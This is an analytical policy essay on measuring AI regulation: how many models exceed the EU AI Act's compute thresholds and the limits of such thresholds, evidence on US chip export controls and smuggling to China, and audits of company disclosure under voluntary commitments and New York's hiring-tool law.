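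The forecasts all show rapid growth. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses a statistical model to estimate that 23 AI models were above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had found 24. The counts are close, though the forecasters used Epoch AI's data to set the size of the largest 2024 model. Their median growth rates imply about 77 models by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts only "notable" models, such as those that were state of the art or highly cited, and counts all versions built on one training run as a single model.

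| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | – | about 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | 165 | 81 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

The ranges in brackets run from Epoch AI's cautious scenario to its aggressive one. The two scenarios differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many of them train very large models.

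An official list would be a much better guide to coverage than any of this. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The Commission doesn't appear to have published one. Its online explanation of what changed in August 2026, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, doesn't give a count of notified models either.

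One indirect clue is that the Commission sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, in late August 2026, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Epoch AI's 33 models came from only 12 developers. The Commission may know of many newer models, or it may have written to companies that have no models above the threshold. It hasn't named the companies, so outsiders can't compare its list with Epoch AI's.

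With an official list of models above the threshold, outsiders could at least look for omissions. If Epoch AI estimated that a model used five times the threshold compute and the model wasn't on the list, either the estimate would be badly wrong or someone would have to explain the omission. The same kind of comparison exposed the CFC-11 emissions, where countries had committed to a number that could be checked.

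### A fixed line and a moving frontier

The EU threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models, and in 2023 it did that fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 50 times the threshold, so a model that barely crosses it today has used far less training compute than the leading models.

European governments noticed this before the rules became enforceable. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that it still hadn't committed to doing so by April 2026, when tens more models were about to cross the threshold.

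Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, with regular reviews. This change would benefit the French company Mistral. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the present threshold, while Schwab and colleagues judge that Mistral has trained nothing above 10^26. Mistral's commercial interest in a higher threshold doesn't make the technical case for it wrong.

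A higher threshold would also go out of date. In Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030, 235 notable models have used more than 10^26 FLOP, but only about 11 a year use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Some of the 235 would be old, since models stay in the count after newer ones overtake them. A regulator could instead set the threshold at a fixed share of the largest known run, but it would need to know that run's size, which developers have stopped publishing.

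### What training compute misses

A compute threshold that catches too many models wastes effort, but one that misses a dangerous model is worse. Even ordinary language models trained with the same amount of compute can differ a good deal in ability. In Epoch AI's check of its own estimates, Qwen-2.5 72B scored like a model with almost twice its training compute, and DeepSeek-v2 scored like one with more than four times its training compute.

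Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger "parent" model, widens the gap. Companies do this mainly because small models are cheaper to run. Training a 30-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6 × parameters × tokens formula, less than a fifth of the EU threshold. Part of the small model's ability comes from the compute used to train its parent, but the Commission's guidelines let developers leave that compute out of the small model's total. They must still count the compute used to generate any private data for the small model. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably all below 10^25 FLOP.

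It is sensible to leave out the parent model's compute, because counting it would put every small model distilled from a large one over the threshold, including many that can do very little. But leaving it out means that regulators can't use a FLOP count to distinguish a weak small model from one that has inherited a dangerous skill.

In reinforcement learning, the developer lets the model attempt tasks, such as maths problems, and adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. The Commission counts the computing this uses towards the model's total, because it treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model that was below the threshold at release could therefore cross it later, so the developer has to keep tracking the total. Outsiders who know only the model's size and the amount of its original training data will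 underestimate the total, because neither figure reflects the computing used for these attempts.

The EU and California thresholds both leave out the computing that goes into using a model, for example to let it reason for longer or make many attempts and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one go, but only 10^24 if it can do much more work per question. The hundredfold difference is not a measurement, but more computing during use can make up for less training. A model's abilities can therefore grow after a regulator has classified it, without any further training.

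Training can also involve more than one organisation. If two companies each use 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and one of them combines the weights, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. The Commission says the compute used to produce all the combined weights counts. The company that sells the combined model therefore needs an accurate figure from its partner, and an investigator who checks only one company's records will find a training run below the threshold.

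### A first filter or a measure of danger?

In a 2024 analysis, the governance researchers Heim and Koessler favour using compute thresholds as a first filter, so that a model that crosses the threshold gets a closer look but isn't presumed dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes up the idea and summarises their analysis of where to set the threshold. A threshold below the frontier is the most cautious but may burden harmless models, while models above the frontier may have new abilities that are hard to predict.

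In that summary, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP was at the frontier and one of 10^26 was above it. With Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, both thresholds are now below the frontier. Governments that thought they were choosing between a moderate threshold and a permissive one now have two cautious ones, because the frontier has moved.

The case for a filter is mostly practical. A FLOP count is available before training and is much cheaper than a serious test for, say, help with biological weapons. If developers above the threshold only have to file a form and run some tests, a few dozen unnecessary cases a year seem tolerable. They become a problem if the regulator has too few staff to handle them, or if the duties are expensive enough to keep small companies out of the market.

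Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argues that compute thresholds are shortsighted. According to Ansari's summary of her case, the relationship between training compute and risk isn't stable, and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Thresholds also don't account for what people can get from a model after training.

Later events largely support her factual claims. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. It also describes leading companies spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods. Those experiments can make the next model more capable, but EU rules don't require developers to count this kind of research, so the official compute total leaves out some of the spending that now matters most.

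But her argument is stronger against using compute to measure danger than against using it as a filter. A filter can raise many false alarms and still be useful, but it has to avoid misses, which here are capable models below the threshold. The Commission can designate these models, including after an alert from its scientific panel, but developers don't have to notify it of them on compute grounds. It has to learn about them some other way, for example from test results after release, when a dangerous model may already be on thousands of computers. This seems to me the weakest part of the EU scheme, and raising the threshold would make it weaker.

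One option is to keep a low compute threshold and add a requirement based on test results, which would catch distilled models and models that improve when given more compute per question. Tests have their own problems, such as the evaluation gap, but they fail for different reasons than FLOP counts do, so each may catch models that the other misses.

### Do the duties reduce risk?

Nobody has yet shown that crossing a threshold makes a model safer. The EU's duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began, such as Llama 3.1 405B. In its explanation of its powers, the Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice". It says it has used these talks to improve how developers assess and reduce risks. That is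 encouraging, but it is the regulator's account of its own work.

A threshold offers one way to measure a law's effect. Models just above and just below it should be similar in most respects, except that the law adds duties to those above. Researchers could compare, for example, how often outside testers get harmful instructions from each group. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, has been used to study other rules with a cutoff, such as scholarships that depend on an exam mark. If pupils just above the mark later earn more than those just below it, the scholarship is the most likely reason.

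For AI, the groups on either side of the line are very small. By my count, six of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list had estimates within 20% above the EU line, and all six predate the duties. Errors in the estimates would put some models in the wrong group. Developers also know where the line is and can choose how long to train, whereas a pupil can't choose to score 71 instead of 69. And a company that builds a safety team for its largest model will probably use the same team for its smaller ones, so both groups would improve and the comparison would not detect the improvement.

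A larger gap between the groups above and below the compute threshold in the next few years would still be informative, but similar records would be hard to interpret.

### What cooperation would add

Most of the uncertainty about training compute comes from lack of access to existing records. Four kinds of access would help, but none would answer the whole question.

Cloud companies record how many chips each customer uses, which type, and for how long, so that they can bill for them. These records give an upper limit on what a customer could have trained on that company's chips. At 40% utilisation, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, so a customer who rented 1 million H100-hours from one provider didn't train a model above the threshold there. Ansari rates such records as usable now. A proposal he cites would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours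 and issue a warning as the total approaches a set share of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

Billing records don't show what the chips were doing. Software can help identify this from patterns of power use, network traffic and chip activity, and one set of classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those tests involved cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the method with uncooperative ones. Each provider also sees only its own customers, and a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider, so its billing records are self-reported.

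Logs from the chips themselves would be more direct evidence. An H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory use and power, but its designers meant them for finding faults, not for giving evidence to a regulator. A secure meter could show how many operations each chip had done, so nobody would need to guess the utilisation. It still wouldn't show which model the operations were for, or whether they were for training at all. In one design that Ansari describes, 10,000 small security circuits would take up less than 1% of the chip. But he says the technology still needs research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years to deploy it widely enough. Several more generations of unmetered chips will be in use by the end of those five and a half to eight years.

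Inspection needs no new technology. Someone who visited a data centre could count the chips and read their model numbers, which satellites can't do. Someone with access to a model's weights could count its parameters exactly and test what the model does, for which the compute threshold is a proxy. The visit wouldn't show how long the chips ran last year, and the weights wouldn't show how many tokens the model was trained on.

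The EU has had part of this power since August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can demand access to a model if discussions with the developer aren't enough. Inspecting data centres in other countries would be much harder, because those countries would have to agree.

Repeating parts of a declared training run could test whether it produced a particular model. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals during training and keep the data used in each interval. An inspector would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training for each, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. Chips don't always round numbers identically, so the developer and inspector would need to agree in advance on how large a difference to allow.

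This could be surprisingly cheap. Suppose a tenth of the intervals in the developer's record are false. The chance that 30 random checks find at least one of them is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If the record has 10,000 intervals, checking 30 of them means checking 0.3% of the run. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that would take about 80,000 chip-hours instead of 26 million. But the inspector would need a trusted place to do the work, along with the training data and the saved copies, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Ansari lists cryptographic proof of training, a related technique, among the least mature methods he reviews.

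Recomputation also works only for declared runs. To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues consider monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers. An employee who knows about a secret training run may provide better evidence than any meter, without the eight years of development a meter would need.

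## Have chip export controls limited China's computing power?

Compute thresholds apply to companies that already have chips, while American export controls try to stop advanced chips from reaching China in the first place. The controls began in October 2022, so customs offices, courts, journalists and chip analysts have had four years to produce evidence about them. The regulated companies control only some of that evidence.

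### What the rules are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, said its 2022 and 2023 controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024, it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that leading AI chips need (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its stated aim is to stop certain foreign actors from "leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology" to threaten American interests (quoted in Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

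The rules are therefore meant to limit what China can buy, make and now rent. These statements include no promise that Chinese AI models will stay any particular distance behind American ones, though people often judge the controls by that gap.

BIS has also kept changing which chips it restricts. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia responded to the first rule with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly than the restricted chips but did about as much arithmetic. BIS restricted both chips in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China the H20, with about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200. BIS began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. President Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025, but in August 2026 the market research firm TrendForce (2026) still considered successful shipments highly uncertain.

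These changes make a simple count of chips misleading. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but together they can do only as much arithmetic as 224,000 H100s. Since July 2025, Beijing may also have done as much as Washington to keep imports low.

The November 2026 rule covers chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which makes 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. This is a strict limit, because 750 H100s at 40% utilisation would take more than ten years to do 10^26 FLOP. The rule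 came too late to affect any of the estimates below.

### Counting chips that nobody declares

Later estimates of chip smuggling into China build on one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). CNAS (2023) had expected only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, to be smuggled in that year.

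The method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) follows CNAS in assuming that 38 to 150 sellers each handled between 204 and 12,000 chips in 2024. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives a total of 120,000 chips. The low ends give fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ends give 1.8 million.

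Epoch AI made a second estimate by adding up public allegations about chips that left the legal supply chain in 2024 and 2025. The total was nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for about nine-tenths of it. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

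The researchers reduced this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters more. Every 100 known chips imply a total of 1,000 if investigators detect 10% of smuggled chips, 400 if they detect 25%, and 125 if they detect 80%. Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate is 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

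The estimate based on allegations had a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, and the estimate based on seller counts had a median of 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging the two estimates narrows the range, but they share some cases and rely on much of the same journalism, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

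ChinaTalk's estimate is 452,000. It starts from CNAS's figure for 2024, so the rough agreement among the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks. ChinaTalk's estimate is also sensitive to single events. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

### Courts and customs offices

Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reported in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations. Such cases are good evidence that smuggling happens, but not of its scale. For example, the Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million of servers reached China, but other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion total did.

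The number of cases also depends on how actively officials investigate. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* cites people familiar with the matter who said BIS staff had to send any request to Nvidia about Megaspeed through the official running the bureau. BIS says it enforces the rules "strictly by the book" and that enforcement is at a record high.

Customs records provide evidence that doesn't depend on American investigators. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a comparison of Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of servers leaving for China. An exporter who is breaking American rules has more reason to mislead Malaysian officials than the buyer has to mislead Chinese officials, because selling the restricted chips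 is legal in China.

If the missing $3.2 billion were all servers like those in the Supermicro case, they would hold about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. But some of the servers may have contained no restricted chips. The two countries may also record goods differently. For example, if servers made in Malaysia pass through Hong Kong, China may record them as imports from Malaysia while Malaysia records them as exports to Hong Kong. The mismatch is therefore consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it.

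A surge in trade is harder to interpret on its own. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Some of those machines may have gone on to China, but buyers were also stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration announced in January 2025. The United States never enforced the rule and has since repealed it.

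Documents that name individual chips give much smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in six months of Chinese university and research purchases, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years. It says these figures almost certainly understate the trade. They set a very low minimum, and most of the difference between that minimum and 660,000 rests on allegations and on assumptions about trade that nobody observed.

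### China's total, and who owns it

ChinaTalk adds the other sources of computing power to its smuggling estimate:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
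| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague made a separate estimate, based on what China needs to train and run its models, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both authors describe large uncertainties, and some of the agreement may be luck.

Chinese figures are lower. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites data from a Chinese industry conference that put national capacity at 788 EFLOPS (788 billion billion 16-bit operations a second) in June 2025, equivalent to about 788,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China is 1.8 million, but it covers a later date and includes smuggled chips, which an official count might omit. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters, which come from Epoch AI, as lower-bound estimates because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

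China has 9% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents if only chips on its territory count, and 14% if rented ones count too. The first figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate, from customs and production data, that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. That implies a sevenfold American lead, but King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects a lead of more than twentyfold in what the two countries will own in 2026, so even the basic ratio is unsettled.

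Chinese companies make about a third of ChinaTalk's total, but not all of that is really domestic. More than half of that third comes from Huawei's Ascend 910C. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix in this chip. Huawei had stockpiled such parts, and smuggled some. Counting these chips as successful substitution would credit Chinese factories with work done in Taiwan and South Korea.

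### Renting the chips instead

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they could not buy, so a count of chips in China would have left out some of the computing power they used. In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

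Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese customers rent from them. King gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents but thinks the true figure is probably near the low end. The upper figure is roughly all the capacity that cloud companies could offer for rent. ChinaTalk asked the four large American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese customers, and none would say.

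A trained model can contain evidence of the kind of chip it was trained on. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, explains a method for finding it that researcher Will DePue published in November 2026. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers generated from a single number called a seed, and divides this work among a chip's processing units. With 48 units, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while with 40 it fills positions 1, 41 and 81, so the same seed produces different patterns on different kinds of chip. Training overwrites most of these numbers, but a few survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data.

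DePue found patterns that match Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after the H100, in six models from four Chinese developers. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he recovered the seed and ran the standard software on a real Blackwell chip, which reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers exactly. An H100 didn't reproduce them. Specially configured AMD chips could explain the patterns in the other five models. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that DePue considers this very unlikely, and exports of those chips to China are restricted too.

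This is the closest thing in AI to the air samples that exposed CFC-11, because the developers published the evidence unintentionally. But it works only on models whose weights anyone can download. It also can't distinguish a smuggled chip in China from a rented one in Malaysia, and it identifies the chip that produced the starting numbers, not the one that did the training. As of mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. If the result holds up, four Chinese developers had access to chips that the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, and they may have gained that access legally.

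### Why the models are closer than the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by about four years. AI Futures Project says in *Why America Wins* that the United States has five times China's computing power, but the group expects Chinese models to be only three to six months behind. That forecast doesn't show whether the lag has grown or shrunk since 2022. Measuring the change would require counting the months between an American model first reaching a given test score and a Chinese model matching it, for models from before and after the controls.

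A simple calculation shows how odd a short lag is. If ability depended only on training compute, and the compute of leading models grew fivefold a year, then

lag in years = ln(compute disadvantage) ÷ ln(5)

A fivefold disadvantage in computing power would put China a year behind, while a lag of three to six months corresponds to a disadvantage of only 1.5 to 2.2 times.

One explanation is that America's chips are divided among many companies, as AI Futures Project points out. Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power and OpenAI 5% to 10%, while DeepSeek has barely 1%. If China pooled its chips in one project, it could match a single American company even with a much smaller national total.

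More efficient training can also make up for having less compute. In an earlier check by Epoch AI, DeepSeek-v2 scored about as well as a model trained with more than four times its compute. A developer that could keep such an advantage would offset most of a fivefold disadvantage in compute, though American companies can copy published methods. Training on an American model's outputs, known as distillation, would narrow the gap further.

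The controls could cut China's computing power in half while China's lag in AI capabilities stayed the same or even shrank. A short lag is therefore compatible with the controls having limited computing power, though it suggests that limiting computing power holds back Chinese AI less than the raw ratio of chips implies.

### What would China have had without the controls?

China's low share of the world's chips can't all be attributed to the controls, because Chinese companies also spend less. AI Futures Project cites public reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. If they had got as much computing power per dollar as American companies, China's share since 2022 might have been about 18%, a quarter of America's 72%, instead of 10%. This estimate is very crude. It applies the 2025 spending ratio to several years of purchases, and without the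 controls Chinese companies might have spent more, but Beijing might still have pushed them towards weaker domestic chips.

A better approach would compare China's AI chip purchases with those of a mix of other countries that resembled it before October 2022. Purchases were small then, so there is little data for matching those countries to China. The controls also affected the comparison countries. When chips are scarce, Nvidia sells the ones it can't sell in China to buyers elsewhere, which raises the comparison countries' purchases and makes the estimated effect of the controls too large.

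Sudden rule changes give a cleaner test, and the best candidate is the 2025 restriction on H20 chips. Since the H20's introduction in 2024, China had bought the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s, or about 15,000 a month if sales lasted about 15 months. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips between April and July. Epoch AI converts that to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, which is also about 15,000 a month.

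This comparison makes smuggling appear to have replaced all the lost sales because it includes some smuggling that would have happened without the restriction. The restriction's effect depends on how much smuggling rose, and measuring that requires an equally good count for the months before April. Epoch AI's model can't supply one, because the researchers assumed that the largest sellers could move more chips while the restriction lasted. The comparison is also based on arithmetic, so it leaves out H20s' unusual strength in running the models that answer users' questions.

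Researchers have used supply-chain models to estimate China's own chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. These estimates depend on assumptions about factories that outsiders can't inspect. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites a CNAS average for Huawei's 2026 output that is less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

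### Working, failing, or both

King concludes that the controls on sales appear to be working on the whole. The best evidence is in manufacturing. Chip designers can redesign a product to fit a rule, and smugglers can move servers, but smuggling can't supply an entire chip industry. Restrictions on equipment keep Huawei's partner SMIC from making circuits as dense as TSMC's, and a shortage of memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses deliberately generous assumptions and still finds Huawei's output falling from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Huawei's large new data centre at Horinger has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

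Critics can point out that the controls had gaps at every stage. Nvidia sold barely weakened chips to China for a year, smugglers supplied perhaps a third of the computing power inside the country, and Chinese developers rented the rest of the computing power they needed. The controls may also have protected Chinese chip makers from foreign competition. TrendForce expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites Huawei's forecast that its AI chip revenue will rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion.

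That 90% is weaker evidence of substitution than it seems, because the domestic share can rise without any increase in domestic production. If a country buys 50 foreign chips and 50 domestic ones, and a ban removes 45 of the foreign ones, the domestic share rises from 50% to 91% even though no more domestic chips are made. Huawei's growing revenue is better evidence, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours the controls, argues that China would probably have created demand for its own chips even without them. This may be right, since China has restricted American chips even when the US government was willing to allow their sale.

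The controls seem to have reduced China's computing power while encouraging it to build an industry that may one day make the controls useless. The balance between these effects should become easier to judge in the next two years. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its foreign parts in 2026. If the manufacturing controls are working, Huawei's output should then fall towards 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. If its output stays at 4% of Nvidia's or rises without more smuggled memory, Chinese factories have improved faster than supporters of the controls expected.

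The November 2026 rule offers another test. Chinese models begun after early 2027 should no longer show traces of Blackwell chips unless someone has a licence, is breaking the rule or smuggled the chips. If licences for Malaysia and its neighbours reduce smuggling, the gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records should shrink, provided smugglers don't switch to another country.

It is harder to test whether the controls sped up China's chip industry, because Beijing was already supporting the industry. One could compare China's progress in AI chips with its progress in ordinary chips that the United States did not restrict. If both accelerated equally after 2022, the controls probably weren't the cause. If only AI chips did, the critics would have a stronger case, though Beijing may have moved money and engineers from ordinary chips to AI chips.

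## Do companies report what the rules require?

Chips pass through customs and use a lot of electricity, so outsiders have something physical to count. Many AI rules instead require companies to produce documents, such as a safety plan, an audit or an incident report. Since 2023, several outside teams have looked for these documents and compared them with what the rules require. They have learned a good deal about what companies disclose, but much less about which companies are breaking the rules.

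### Eight promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report faults, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they kept these promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original commitments. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase describes. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the team settled the rest by discussion. That agreement is less impressive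 than it sounds, because the companies earned about half of all the points and two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as one to advance privacy.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3% and Apple came last with 13.3%. On third-party reporting, which mostly meant offering bounties to people who find faults, the average was 34.4% and eight companies scored zero. The average for the security of model weights was only 17%, with eleven companies at zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the company scores fit only the lower figure.)

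A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well and say nothing about it, because a detailed description of its security measures would help a thief. That excuse doesn't apply to bounties, since a bounty that nobody has heard of won't attract any reports. The low score for third-party reporting is therefore better evidence of a broken promise than the even lower score for security.

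High scores can also be misleading. Watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-generated images and audio, had the highest average score, 92.2%, but companies that make neither images nor audio automatically got full marks. The average among the eight that make either was 83.9%. Every company also got a point for having a forum for sharing information, because all 16 had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. They got the point whether or not they shared any information about risks there.

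These problems affect any study that relies on public documents, because these documents show what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company can get a point for a practice it describes but doesn't follow, or a zero for one it follows but doesn't disclose.

We also can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's practices were already closer to the commitments. The same selection problem makes it hard to tell what pollution treaties achieved.

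### A falling transparency score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much companies disclosed before the newest laws took effect, though it doesn't test compliance with any particular rule. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release.

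The fall is partly due to changes in how the researchers scored companies. They replaced many indicators and made several others harder to satisfy, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. They also scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 every company submitted a report on itself, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information for six companies. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

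The newcomers can't explain the whole fall, because six companies from the 2024 edition lost an average of 15.5 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Amazon lost 2 points, Mistral lost 37, and Meta fell from 60 to 31. Harder questions could explain much of that drop. The most convincing evidence of a real decline is a company no longer answering a question it used to answer. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Comparing only the questions that stayed the same would show how common this is.

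### Which employers does New York's law cover?

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to hiring software since July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and gender bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in late 2023, as a keen applicant might, for up to half an hour each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had published an audit report.

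More than 5% of employers may have obeyed the law, because an employer that doesn't use such a tool has nothing to publish. The law also covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, an employer meets this test if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and two employers using identical software could have different duties, depending on how much weight their managers give its output.

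Nobody outside the companies knows how many employers the law covers, so outsiders can't calculate what share of them complied. The share that published an audit is 5% if the law covered all 267 employers, but 70% if it covered only 20. The researchers call this "null compliance", because a missing report doesn't prove whether the employer obeyed the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it prefers not to publish. It may also have published a report where the students couldn't find it.

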